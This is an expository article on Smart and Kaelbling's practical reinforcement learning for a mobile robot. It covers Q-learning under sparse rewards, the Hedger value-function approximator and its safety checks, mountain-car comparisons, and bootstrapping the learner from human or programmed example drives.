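# Leslie Kaelbling and William Smart on practical reinforcement learning for mobile robots

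## Why plain reinforcement learning was too slow on a real robot

Between 2000 and 2002, the computer scientists William Smart and Leslie Pack Kaelbling worked out how a mobile robot could learn a simple driving task by trial and error in about two hours. Smart was Kaelbling's doctoral student at Brown University; by the end of the work he had moved to Washington University in St. Louis and she to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The results appear in three documents. *Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2000) introduced the learning algorithm. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Smart, 2002), his dissertation, gave the full account. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002), a conference paper, described the robot experiments more briefly.

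Code that steers a robot tends to fill up with constants that somebody has to retune for every new building. Smart and Kaelbling wanted to spare programmers this tedious job by having them state what the robot should achieve and letting a learning program work out how. Smart considered learning worth using only if it gave a better controller than a reasonably experienced programmer could write in about the same time, or an equally good one sooner. A method that needed weeks of driving would fail that test, however good its final behaviour.

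### States, rewards and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions, without being told the right action. At each time step it observes a state (in a corridor, say, its position and heading), takes an action (a rate of turn) and receives a number, the reward. It has to find a policy (a rule that gives the action to take in each state) that collects a lot of reward over time. Later rewards count for less, because the learning algorithm multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, which Smart used for corridor driving, a reward of 10 a hundred steps away is worth about 3.7 now.

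Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates, for each state *s* and action *a*, the expected discounted total of future reward after taking *a* in *s* and acting optimally from then on. This number is the Q-value, and once the learner knows the Q-values the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest one. The plain version keeps its estimates in a table. When an action takes the robot from *s* to a new state *s′* and brings reward *r*, the algorithm changes one entry:

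$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

In the corridor task, α is 0.2, γ is 0.99, and the reward is 10 for reaching the far end and zero everywhere else. If every table entry starts at zero, the first drive changes only the entry for the step that carries the robot into the end zone, which becomes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. On a second drive along the same path, the entry for the step before it becomes 0.2 × 0.99 × 2, or about 0.4, and the last step's entry rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. The value of the goal spreads back by one step per drive. Smart's robot covered at most about 13 cm between decisions, so a 10 m corridor is at least 75 steps long, and in a plain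 table the entry for the first step would stay at zero until about the 75th drive.

With enough experience, the table converges to the true Q-values, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Under these conditions, the final values don't depend on how the learner chose its actions. Researchers call an algorithm with this property off-policy. Smart chose Q-learning mainly because it is off-policy, so he could let a bad driver generate the experience and still hope for a good policy.

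### Continuous states and scarce data

The table requires a manageable number of states, but a robot's sensor readings vary more or less continuously, so somebody has to divide them into discrete ranges. Smart considers a robot with 24 sonar sensors, each returning a value between 0 and 32,000. Even if the programmer reduces each reading to "close" or "far", there are 2^24 states, almost 16.8 million.

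Coarse cells can also rule out the right behaviour. Smart gives the example of a vehicle on a line from 0 to 1 that should drive toward 0.5 from either side and stop there. If the line is divided into four equal cells, the goal falls on the boundary between the second and third. No cell represents being at the goal, so the vehicle shuttles back and forth across it forever. With five cells, the middle one runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the vehicle stops somewhere inside it, near the goal but usually not at it. Narrower cells bring it closer but increase the number of states. A designer who knew where the goal was could place the cells well, but learning was supposed to make such task-specific knowledge unnecessary.

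A real robot also gathers experience slowly. Smart calculates that if the state could change 50 times a second, an hour would yield 180,000 state-action pairs, and he calls even this extremely optimistic for a machine that must physically move to reach a new state. His own robot was a B21r, a cylindrical machine from Real World Interface whose four wheels steer together so that it can turn on the spot. In the corridor it made a decision every third of a second, and its batteries limited a session to about six hours, or 64,800 decisions. (Elsewhere in the same experiment Smart puts a step at about half a second, which would lower the total to 43,200.) At the higher figure, the robot would need around 259 full sessions to see each of the 16.8 million sonar states once, trying one action in each and never repeating a state.

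Making decisions more often would not have helped much. The laser rangefinder used in these experiments delivered about 2.3 scans a second and was accurate to roughly 5 cm either way. The robot moved 3 to 13 cm between decisions. With a shorter interval, measurement error would have obscured the actual change of state.

Another example in the dissertation shows how much data a table can need. As a reference for his simulations, Smart trained a table on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. He divided position, velocity and action into 100 values each, which makes a million entries, and used 10 billion simulated steps. A robot making three decisions a second would take just over a century to gather that much data. Smart wanted something close to the optimal policy, so the table probably got far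 more data than a merely decent controller would have needed, but the gap between 10 billion and 64,800 is still enormous.

This applies less to the tasks the robot actually faced than the sonar example suggests. The experiments did not use the sonars. Smart instead gave the learner a few hand-designed quantities computed from the laser and the wheels' odometry, three of them in the corridor task. With ten cells for each quantity and ten possible turns, a table would have 10,000 entries, and a six-hour session could in principle visit each one six times. With twenty of each, it would have 160,000 entries, too many for a session to cover. The number of entries therefore rules out a fine table, though a coarse one would be possible but unattractive. Smart and Kaelbling used Hedger instead of a table, an estimator that generalises from stored experience. They still faced the harder problem of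 getting any useful experience in the first place.

### Random actions and sparse rewards

A learner with an empty table has no reason to prefer one action to another. This does no harm in a simulation, because the program can restart the world after every crash. A real robot that picks its actions arbitrarily may drive into a wall and damage the wall or itself. It may also go nowhere. Smart gives the example of repeatedly ordering full speed forwards for a tenth of a second and then full speed backwards for a tenth of a second, which doesn't move the robot because inertia and slack in the gears absorb the commands.

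Smart and Kaelbling used sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. In the corridor task, the robot got 10 for reaching the far end. In the other task, driving to a target point past an obstacle, it got 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. While every entry is still zero, an update with a reward of zero changes nothing. The robot therefore learns nothing, even from hours of driving, until it happens to reach its first reward or penalty.

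A dense reward, one that is nonzero at most steps, would get round this. For the corridor, Smart suggests the distance to the nearest wall minus the distance to the end, which would give the robot feedback on how well it was doing after every step. He admits that his own sparse reward was a very poor choice if the only aim was to learn to follow corridors. He chose it partly to make the test hard, because a system that copes with sparse rewards should also cope with dense ones, while the reverse need not be true. The reason he thought more compelling was that sparse rewards are easy to write down. They correspond to events such as arriving or hitting something, and a bystander who can't program could give them by pressing a button.

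The second reason seems right, as one of Smart and Kaelbling's own examples of a dense reward suggests. For obstacle avoidance, they mention the sum of the distances to the obstacles divided by the distance to the goal. This reward is positive at every step and grows as the robot nears the goal. If arriving ends the run, a robot could collect more reward by staying just short of the goal than by reaching it, unless the designer adds a large enough bonus for arrival. Because a dense reward can change the task in this way, success with a sparse reward does not guarantee success with a badly designed dense one, which also weakens the first reason a little.

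### How earlier robots coped

Other groups had already got real robots to learn by reinforcement, by building in much of their own knowledge. In *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Asada, Noda and colleagues taught a robot with a camera to shoot a ball into a goal. As Smart describes it, they used their knowledge of the game to reduce each camera image to one of just 319 states, based on the distances and relative directions of the ball and the goal. They also started training with easy situations close to the goal before moving on to harder ones. Asada and colleagues reported that this schedule cut learning time from exponential to almost linear in the number of states.

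Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell at IBM worked with a robot called OBELIX that pushed boxes around a room. It had five actions and 18 bits of sensor information, which gave about a quarter of a million states. In *Automatic Programming of Behavior-Based Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (1991, with a journal version in 1992), they split the task by hand into finding a box, pushing it and getting unstuck. Each part had its own reward and its own rule for when it applied, and a fixed order of priority settled conflicts. They had first tried a single learner that was rewarded only while it was pushing a box, which they called unsuccessful. Over runs of 2,000 steps, the single learner spent 27 or 35 steps pushing, depending on how it generalised between states, while the divided learner spent 65 or 72. Mahadevan and Connell attributed the low figures for both partly to how badly sonar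 detects boxes. The comparison still fits the argument about sparse rewards, because splitting the task made rewards more frequent. In a companion paper, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, they named infrequent rewards as the cause of slow learning on robots.

Kaelbling had surveyed this record a few years earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Kaelbling, Littman and Moore called the promise of programming by reward and punishment "beguiling" and the obstacles formidable. They found that each of a handful of working applications had needed extra knowledge from its programmers, and concluded that for complex problems "we must give up tabula rasa learning techniques". So Smart and Kaelbling accepted the need for prior knowledge. They wanted a way to supply it that was easier than designing the states or dividing up the task by hand,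 and that did not require an expert.

### Simulated robots without examples

Smart and Kaelbling used simulation to estimate how long a robot would take to learn without help. Learning time under a sparse reward depends mostly on the wait for the first reward, so they measured only that wait. In one set of runs, they placed a simulated robot in a 10 m corridor, facing in a random direction within the half-circle towards the goal. It drove forward at the same speeds as the real robot, up to 0.4 m a second and slower near the walls, and chose a random turning rate at each step. They repeated this with several limits on how sharply it could turn. The fastest time to the end of the corridor was slightly over two hours, compared with 25 seconds for a robot driving straight down the middle. The real robot, which began by learning from the driving of a person or a simple program, finished all its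 corridor training in about two hours.

The other set dealt with homing, which is the obstacle task without the obstacle. The robot started 1, 2 or 3 m from the target, pointing straight at it, and succeeded if it came within 20 cm. Each run could last up to a week of simulated time. Smart and Kaelbling drew the turns from a normal distribution centred on zero. The dissertation also gives success rates for turns drawn uniformly.

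| Starting distance | Successful runs, normal turns | Average time of the successful runs | Successful runs, uniform turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 46.2% | 2.03 hours | 45.5% |
| 2 m | 25.0% | 6.24 hours | 26.8% |
| 3 m | 18.7% | 6.54 hours | 28.6% |

At the task's fixed speed of 0.1 m a second, a straight drive from 3 m away takes 28 seconds. With random turning, about four runs in five failed, and the successful ones took over six hours on average, which is longer than the batteries last. If each failed run is counted as a week, the mean from 3 m rises to nearly 138 hours.

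The exact figures are uncertain. Smart's confidence bounds on the average times are about eight hours wide, and he doesn't give the number of runs behind the percentages. With uniform turns, the robot did slightly better from 3 m than from 2 m, which is most likely noise. But noise can't plausibly explain the difference between several hours and a few minutes.

A bigger worry is whether the comparison was fair. The simulated robot chose a new random turn at every step, and successive turns tend to cancel out. Nobody brought it back when it got lost, whereas in the real obstacle trials the experimenters ended a run once the robot had strayed too far to return. The simulated robot might well have found the target much sooner if it had been returned to its starting point every few minutes, facing the target. Smart and Kaelbling acknowledge that a better-informed way of choosing actions could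 beat theirs, but argue that a standard learner would not have the necessary knowledge of the task.

That reply is too quick, because some better ways of exploring need no such knowledge, including one that Smart describes. The learner starts with every Q-value set higher than any real one could be. Suppose they all start at 2 in the homing task, where γ is 0.9 and α is 0.2. The value of an action that brings no reward drops to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.96, so on the next visit to that state the learner picks an untried action, whose value is still 2. It therefore works through the actions systematically instead of drifting. Smart also cites theoretical results showing that the expected time to a first reward can grow exponentially with the size of the environment for a learner that knows nothing, while directed exploration can keep the growth polynomial. He answers that the difficulties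 are worse in continuous spaces, and he dismisses systematic exploration as not very practical for his kind of task. He may be right, though he did not run the comparison. Trying every action everywhere would again run up against the limit of 64,800 decisions, and a real robot would drive into walls.

Smart says he did not run the real robot without examples either. The simulations assumed ideal motion and perfect sensors, so a real robot turning at random would probably have done no better. How often a learner without examples reaches a reward also depends on the task. In mountain-car, a random policy reaches the goal from about a quarter of the starting points, because gravity helps move the car. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every game of backgammon ends, so useful rewards arrive fairly often. A robot in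 open space may wander for a long time without reaching a reward.

Smart and Kaelbling concluded that the homing runs demonstrate "the necessity of example trajectories", meaning recorded drives supplied by a person or a program. The runs are strong evidence against relying on undirected random turning, but they don't show that examples are the only remedy. Smart acknowledges that a robot might succeed if its training runs started at the goal and then gradually further away, much like the easy-first schedule used with the ball-shooting robot. Somebody would still have to know where the goal was and put the robot next to it.

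## Estimating action values safely from little data

Thirty supplied drives down a 10 m corridor, at about 80 steps each, give the robot about 2,400 stored steps, most of them along similar paths. The learner has to generalise from these to estimate Q-values for combinations of position, heading and turn it has never tried. Value-function approximation does this by replacing the table of Q-values with a fitted function, but the obvious way to make that replacement can fail completely. In 2000, Smart and Kaelbling presented Hedger as an algorithm that approximates the value function safely and learns quickly from a small amount of data.

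### How errors feed on themselves

Unlike ordinary regression, which trains on measurements, Q-learning trains partly on its own predictions, because each update uses the estimated value of the next state. An error in that estimate therefore enters the training value, and the fitted function may enlarge the error.

Suppose a single number *x* describes the state, every true value is 0, and the learner has stored one estimate at *x* = 0 and another at *x* = 1. From *x* = 1 the robot always moves to *x* = 3 without reward, and γ is 0.9. The estimate at 0 is correct, but the estimate at 1 is 0.1. A straight line through the two points predicts 0.3 at *x* = 3, so the new training value for *x* = 1 is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. After a second round it is 0.73, and after a third it is 1.97. A weighted average of the two stored values would predict at most 0.1 at *x* = 3, so the new training value would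 be at most 0.09, and the error would shrink toward 0 over repeated rounds.

Boyan and Moore (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of failure in very simple problems. In one, an agent crosses a unit square in steps of 0.05, with a penalty of 0.5 per step, to reach the top right corner. The true total penalty from a point (*x*, *y*) is a tilted plane, 20 − 10*x* − 10*y*. Linear regression took more than 500 rounds of updates to find it. Quadratic regression can represent the same plane, and it fitted each round's values more closely, but it never settled. The early estimates are flat across most of the square and dip near the goal, and a quadratic that bends to follow the dip is too low at the opposite corner. In the next round, walking away from the goal therefore appeared to bring a smaller penalty, which lowered the estimates at that corner further, and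 the resulting policy was the reverse of the right one.

Fitting the function locally did not always prevent divergence. Locally weighted regression (LWR) fits a new linear model for each query, giving the most weight to nearby stored points. It worked on the plain square and on a car-on-a-hill problem. But when Boyan and Moore added two puddles with high penalties to the square, LWR reliably diverged, although it could fit the true values almost perfectly. A neural network diverged on both the puddle and hill problems. The learner had a complete model of the world in all these runs, so scarce or noisy data did not cause the failures. Smart cites later evidence from Richard Sutton that a suitable function, trained along actual trajectories, can avoid such failures, though without a general guarantee. Hedger builds on LWR, so the puddle result applies to it fairly directly.

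Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, identified a class of functions that avoid the problem. Take any two sets of target values, *f* and *g*, and fit a function to each. The fitting is safe if it never enlarges the biggest difference between them:

$$\max_x |\hat f(x)-\hat g(x)| \le \max_x |f(x)-g(x)|$$

(The dissertation prints this condition without the maxima, but even averages don't satisfy that version.) With a full model of the world, each round of updates shrinks the biggest difference between two sets of estimates by the factor γ. If the fitting step doesn't enlarge this difference, the estimates converge to a single answer. Locally weighted averaging (LWA), which predicts a weighted average of nearby stored values, meets the condition.

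A robot has no full model, and the driving it learns from changes as its value estimates change. In *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, Gordon constructed a small example of this situation in which sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, oscillated forever, even though the function only forced certain pairs of actions to share a value. Smart and Kaelbling call LWA "guaranteed safe" in their 2002 paper, and they are right that its values cannot grow without bound, but those values might still never converge.

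### Why Smart stored every data point

LWA is safe, but it tends to flatten slopes and cut off peaks. Smart wanted a method that learned more from each data point. It also had to take in points one at a time, estimate how reliable each prediction was, and keep what it had learned about places the robot hadn't visited recently.

The neural networks of the time did poorly on most of this. They typically needed many examples, spread well over the input space, to make reasonable predictions. They discarded each example after training on it, so they had no stored data from which to judge confidence. Training in one area could also overwrite what the network had learned about another, a serious fault on a robot, whose data arrive along one continuous path. Smart acknowledged that several reinforcement-learning systems had used neural networks successfully, but those systems had plentiful data and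 could mostly generate it in any order. He chose to keep every data point and fit a model only when a query arrived. This makes each prediction slower, though a search tree that groups nearby points reduces the delay.

### How Hedger makes a prediction

Hedger first joins the state and the action into one query. In the corridor task, this is a list of four numbers, three for the state and one for the rate of turn. Hedger then finds the *k* stored points nearest to the query by straight-line distance. A linear model in four dimensions has five unknowns, so *k* must be at least five. If there are too few stored points, Hedger skips the regression and returns a fallback value.

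The next step tests whether the query lies among the retrieved points or outside them, where a linear model would be extrapolating. An exact boundary around the points is expensive to compute in several dimensions, so Smart used an approximate elliptical one. If the rows of a matrix *X* hold the retrieved points, the query *x* passes when

$$x^{T}(X^{T}X)^{-1}x \;\le\; \max_i v_{ii}, \qquad V = X(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}$$

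The left side grows as the query moves away from the centre of the points. *V* is the hat matrix of ordinary regression, and its diagonal entries are the values that the same formula gives for the stored points. A query passes if it is no more of an outlier than the most extreme stored point.

For five points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a constant 1 added to each row for the intercept, a query at *x* scores 1/5 + (*x* − 2)²/10. The end points score 0.6, which sets the limit. A query at 3.5 scores 0.425 and passes, while one at 5 scores 1.1 and fails. Without the constant, the formula would measure distance from zero instead of from the centre, and a query at −3 would pass.

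The test can also accept a query in the middle of nowhere. Smart gives the example of points arranged in a C, whose ellipse takes in the empty space inside the curve. It happens even on a line. With points at 0, 1, 9 and 10, the lowest score of all goes to a query at 5, four units from the nearest data. Hedger has a partial remedy, which is to ignore points whose weight in the regression would fall below a threshold κ. If too few points remain, it returns the fallback. The weight of a point at distance *d* is

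$$k = e^{-(d/h)^2}$$

where the bandwidth *h* sets how quickly influence fades, so the cutoff should be *d* ≤ *h*√(−ln κ). The dissertation leaves out the minus sign, which would mean taking the square root of a negative number. With κ = 0.01, Hedger keeps points within about 2.15 bandwidths.

If the query passes, Hedger fits the local linear model and evaluates it at the query. Smart illustrates the weighting with the points (1, 2), (4, 4), (5, 4), (6, 4) and (9, 2). When all five count equally, the best line is flat at 3.2. Giving the two end points half the weight of the others raises it to 3.714. The algorithm multiplies each point's row by its weight before fitting, so the squared errors of the end points count a quarter as much as the others, and the height of the line is (0.25 × 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0.25 × 2)/3.5. If their squared errors counted half as much, the height would be 3.5. A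 point's influence therefore falls off with distance faster than the kernel function does.

With a very small bandwidth, nearly all the weights vanish and the fit becomes unstable, while a very large one turns the model into a single global line. Hedger can choose a bandwidth for each region by predicting every stored point from the others and keeping the one that gives the smallest error.

Finally, Hedger rejects a prediction that no sequence of rewards could produce. If the largest reward seen so far is *r*max, then collecting it at every step forever would be worth *r*max/(1 − γ). This limit is very loose for a sparse reward. In the corridor, with a reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, it is 1,000, but the robot collects the reward only once per drive, so no true Q-value exceeds 10. Smart also offers a tighter limit for tasks with at most *n* steps. The printed version has a sign wrong and should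 read

$$Q_{max} = r_{max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\,n+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

For *n* = 100, the corrected formula gives a limit of about 638. The printed formula, whose numerator is γ^(*n*+1) + 1, gives about 1,362, which is higher than the limit for an endless drive. Even the corrected limit would allow an estimate 60 times too high.

When any of these checks fails, the basic algorithm returns a constant, usually zero. A better version, which Smart and Kaelbling called standard in 2002, returns the LWA prediction instead. Returning zero isn't always cautious. If the only reward is positive, zero makes an untried action look worthless, but if the robot knows that another action ends in a collision, an untried action valued at zero looks attractive by comparison.

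### Updating values and choosing actions

After each step, Hedger applies the usual Q-learning rule, with its own predictions in place of the table entries, and stores the result, *q*new, as a new point. The older points nearby may now be out of date. Suppose the robot has driven through a place many times without ever reaching the goal. Its stored values there are all zero, and one new positive value among them would barely change the local fit. Hedger therefore moves each point *i* that contributed to the prediction towards the new value, in proportion to its weight *k*ᵢ:

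$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \alpha\,k_i\,(q_{new} - q_i)$$

At α = 0.2, the value of a neighbour with weight 0.5 moves a tenth of the way toward the new value. This heuristic assumes that nearby states and actions have similar values. That is doubtful next to an obstacle, where a slightly smaller turn can cause a crash.

Finding the best action also takes more work than with a table, because the rate of turn varies continuously. Hedger holds the state fixed and treats the Q-value as a curve over possible turning rates. It samples several rates and uses pairwise bisection, a statistical method, to narrow down the region that probably contains the peak. Brent's method, which repeatedly fits parabolas, then finds the peak within that region. Smart found that Brent's method alone often stopped at a lower peak. Each sample requires a full Hedger prediction, and the search works for only one action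 dimension, which was enough for his robot because a fixed rule set its forward speed.

### Tests on simulated cars

Smart tested the parts of Hedger on the mountain-car problem. The reward was 1 for reaching the top of the right-hand hill and −1 for backing too far up the left one. (The printed equations of motion can't be the ones he ran, because their gravity term would overwhelm the engine almost everywhere.) He tried all 32 combinations of five optional features, starting each with ten human-driven examples. After every ten training runs, he tested the learned policy from 100 starting points, for up to 200 steps each.

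The hull test and the correction of neighbouring points each significantly improved total reward, steps and success rate. Choosing the bandwidth automatically improved only the reward, though Smart compared it with a fixed bandwidth he had already tuned for this task. Falling back on LWA instead of a constant had no significant effect, and neither did a technique for passing rewards back along a drive more quickly. Smart switched the hull test and the range check on and off together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The range check is so loose that I expect the hull test produced most of the improvement.

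He then compared Hedger with LWA alone and with the CMAC, a popular method that divides the input space into overlapping regions and averages the responses of those containing the query. The rest of the system, which the dissertation calls JAQL, stayed the same.

| Method | Average steps (failures count as 200) | Reached the goal | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finely divided Q-table | 52.0 | 100% | 10 billion steps |
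| JAQL with Hedger | 70.9 ± 5.5 | 95.3% ± 2.8 | 500 |
| LWA | 78.5 ± 3.8 | 92.6% ± 2.5 | 500 |
| CMAC | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 88.4% ± 2.0 | 5,000 |
| Always drive right | 72.1 | 80% | none |

Hedger and LWA did not differ significantly in their final results. But Hedger came close to its final level after about ten runs of controlling the car itself, and during those runs it did significantly better than LWA on all three measures. This early performance matters most on a robot, where every run takes time. Smart and Kaelbling later wrote that Hedger learns faster than LWA alone, and the dissertation's results support this for mountain-car, the only task on which it compares the two.

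The CMAC needed about 3,000 runs to reach its best level, even though Smart gave it a penalty of 1 on every step to help it learn faster than it did from the sparse reward. Because of that penalty, its total reward is not comparable with the others. The bottom row of the table shows that a car that simply drives right averages about as many steps as the learned policies, so learning mainly improved reliability. Hedger still took 36% more steps than the Q-table.

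The hull test rejected many queries at first. When the learned policy took over from the human drivers, Hedger could make a regression prediction for only about 65% of the queries in the evaluation runs. That share rose above 95% with experience, and the approximate ellipse probably rejected some of the remaining queries by mistake.

In the line-car problem, a car starts at one end of a line and has to stop in the middle. The reward is dense, −(*p*² + *a*²) at each step for position *p* and acceleration *a*, so Smart supplied no example drives. His comparison figures came from *Experiments With Reinforcement Learning in Problems With Continuous State and Action Spaces*, by Santamaria, Sutton and Ram. After 50 training runs, JAQL scored −3.08 ± 0.46, against −3.51 ± 0.45 for their CMAC and −2.52 ± 0.45 for a method that used built-in knowledge of the goal to store extra detail near it. The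 best possible score is −1.43. Smart concluded that JAQL was not significantly worse than the method with goal knowledge, though by the same reasoning it was not significantly better than the CMAC.

None of the methods came close to the optimum. Smart argues convincingly that this is because the value function flattens out near the goal, until the differences between actions are smaller than the prediction errors. More training can't fix this unless it also makes the predictions more accurate. A reward given only at the goal would make the slope steeper there, so in this respect a sparse reward can be easier to learn from.

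### Missing guarantees and later work

Smart had no proof that Hedger converges. The range check stops its values from growing without limit, but Gordon's stronger result doesn't apply, even to queries that pass the hull test. In the example with points at 0 to 4, an equally weighted regression at 3.5 multiplies the five stored values by −0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. If the first value is too low by 1 and the others are too high by 1, the prediction is too high by 1.2. Discounting by 0.99 still leaves an error of about 1.19, larger than any of the original errors. Smart thought the existing checks were unlikely to be enough to bring Hedger under Gordon's theorem, but he hoped further restrictions might.

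At about the same time, Ormoneit and Glynn presented a related method that did have a convergence proof, in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems*. To value an action in a given state, the method finds the recorded occasions on which the agent took that action in similar states, and takes a weighted average of the estimated values of the states that followed. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they behave like the transition probabilities of a small artificial world made up of the recorded states, which a standard algorithm can solve. Ormoneit and Glynn proved that the estimates converge to a unique answer and that, under suitable conditions, the policy approaches the optimum as data accumulate. The method keeps the original transitions and recomputes every value from them, so it doesn't need a heuristic for correcting old values.

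Ormoneit and Glynn's method has stronger theoretical support than Hedger, but it would not have replaced Hedger directly. The proofs assume a finite list of actions and data from a fixed strategy, while Smart's robot chose from a continuous range of turns and changed its driving as it learned. Ormoneit and Glynn tested their method on dividing money between shares and a riskless asset. A later dissertation, *Convergence of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Continuous Domains* (2014), proved that a variant of Q-learning for continuous states and actions eventually learns an optimal policy with probability one. It also describes kernel methods as requiring a lot of computation and poorly suited to problems with many dimensions. Proofs that assume unlimited data are of limited use when only two hours of driving data are available.

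Extrapolation is more dangerous when the learner cannot gather new data. A robot that overrates an action will eventually try it and discover the mistake. With a fixed set of recordings, nothing corrects the mistake, and the search for the best action tends to pick the untried actions that the fitted function overrates. Researchers now call this setting offline reinforcement learning and the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2010) took an approach similar to Hedger's, avoiding regions where the recorded data are too sparse to generalise safely. In its experiments, this could produce more cautious policies than standard methods with fitted functions. It also gives a condition on how densely the data must cover the space for the method to find an optimal sequence of actions from a given start, which Smart did not have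 for Hedger's hull.

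## Starting the learner from human example drives

Hedger needs some useful experience to generalise from, so Smart and Kaelbling split learning into two phases in JAQL, the framework Smart built around Hedger. A simple program or a person with a joystick first drives the robot while the learner observes, and then the learned policy takes control.

### Who drives, and when control passes over

At each step of phase one, the learner receives the state, the driver's action, the reward and the next state. It passes these to Hedger, which updates its Q-values as if the learner had chosen the action. The driver has to keep the robot safe and take it to places where rewards and penalties occur.

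Because the driver steers the robot directly, the data are already in terms of the robot's own sensors and motors. A robot that learned by watching a person would first have to translate the person's movements into movements of its own, very different body. The driver also doesn't need to know anything about sensors or reinforcement learning.

In phase two, the robot usually takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value and keeps learning. If a program did the driving in phase one, it can now serve as an adviser. When Hedger has too little nearby data for a confident prediction, JAQL uses the program's choice of action, on the assumption that it will at least be safe. An earlier system by Utgoff and Clouse, which Smart describes among related work, consulted a teacher after its own choice had caused a significant error. Hedger's check can bring in the adviser before the robot moves,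 which matters more on a machine that can hit a wall. But Smart did not include the adviser among the six features he tested on the mountain-car task, so it is unclear how much it helps.

Smart had no automatic test for when to switch phases. A model of the robot's movements can be tested on held-back data because the recordings show how the robot actually moved, but they don't contain the true Q-values needed to test the learner in the same way. Comparing the learner's choices with the driver's doesn't help either, since the driver may be bad. So the programmer fixed the length of phase one in advance or, as Smart says elsewhere in the dissertation, the human controller switched when the system seemed to have learned enough to be safe.

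The experimenters had some evidence from tests of the learned policy. After every five training runs, they turned learning off and let the policy drive from a fixed set of starting positions. This was a reasonable test, but it put the learner in control of the robot during phase one, at least for short periods, and so gave up part of the safety the phase was meant to provide.

Smart wanted a later version to switch by itself, and at different times in different parts of the state space. The adviser already does this crudely by letting the learner drive where it has data and the program take over elsewhere. But the learned values can still be poor where there is plenty of data, because Hedger will predict zero wherever the driver's visits never led to a reward.

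### How poor driving can teach good values

The obvious way to use a recorded drive is to train a supervised learner to reproduce the driver's action in each recorded state. Smart cites Pomerleau's small truck, which learned to steer from a human driver in this way. Most drivers stayed in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained few examples from elsewhere, and Pomerleau had to generate more using the geometry of the sensors and the road. Copying also limits the learner to roughly the driver's level of skill. Smart objected that anybody who already knows the right action in every state might as well program it directly.

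JAQL uses the drives to estimate what actions are worth. Suppose two drivers pass through the same midpoint on the way to a goal, and each half of the route takes one step if driven directly and three if driven badly. One driver does only the first half directly and the other does only the second half directly, so both take four steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, each drive is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the start.

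Q-learning has a practical advantage here because it is off-policy. It calculates the value of the direct action at the start from the best known action at the midpoint, which comes from the other drive. Once the estimates settle, the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the learned policy reaches the goal in two steps, by a route that neither driver took. Sarsa learns the value of the policy that is driving, so it would use the first driver's next action instead and arrive at 0.73.

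Smart even writes that the supplied policy can be "arbitrarily bad and still be useful". In his closing chapter he adds that this holds in theory. That qualification is important because the convergence guarantee applies only when values are stored in a table and the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and thirty drives are far too few for that. If neither driver had taken the direct route from the midpoint, the data would not have shown that the route existed. If every drive misses the goal and avoids collisions, all the rewards are zero and the learner starts phase two with no information about the task.

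Bad examples can also do harm once a fitted function replaces the table. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, used neural networks for Q-learning and found that replaying old actions indiscriminately gave bad performance. A long series of bad experiences can make a network's value estimates too low for good actions elsewhere. Lin therefore replayed only actions that the current policy still had some chance of choosing (at least 1% in his final setting). This should be less of a problem for Hedger, because each new value affects only nearby points, but a disastrous turn can still lower the estimate for a slightly different turn that would have been fine.

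The robot experiments provide good evidence that the method can learn from clumsy example drives, but very little about drives that fail. Smart and Kaelbling describe the joystick driving in one corridor as quite sloppy, though those drives eventually reached the goal. They list how mixing good and bad drives affects learning speed as an open question.

### Why wobbly drives are useful

The corridor program set the robot's turn rate by multiplying the angle to a target point further down the corridor by a constant, the gain. With a fixed gain of 0.3, the robot would turn at 0.06 radians a second whenever the angle was 0.2 radians. The learner's data would include no other turn rate at that angle, so Hedger's regression could not separate the effect of the turn from the effect of the angle.

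Smart therefore drew a new gain between 0.1 and 0.5 for each drive. At an angle of 0.2, the examples then included turns between 0.02 and 0.10 radians a second. This was better, but these turns were all gentle and in the right direction, while the robot could turn at up to 1 radian a second either way. The program gave the learner no examples of what happens after a sharp turn or a wrong one.

A person with a joystick can easily show the robot both mistakes and recoveries. In the other corridor experiment, the driver headed roughly for the goal but deliberately added wiggles and wrong turns. A wrong turn followed by a correction teaches the learner the value of a mistake and how to recover from it, which the robot will need to know as soon as it makes its own mistakes. Smart needed only ten of these drives, compared with 30 from the program, but the two corridors had different lengths and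 he did not run a controlled comparison.

Phase two could not easily make up for poor coverage, because its exploration was cautious. On the robot, JAQL explored one time in five, by adding random noise to the action it currently rated best. In the corridor the noise had a variance of 0.001, which puts 95% of exploratory turns within about 0.06 radians a second of the preferred one. (Smart gives 0.095, but that is three standard deviations and covers 99.7%.) This kept the robot from making wild turns, but it also meant the robot mostly tried small variations on what it already did.

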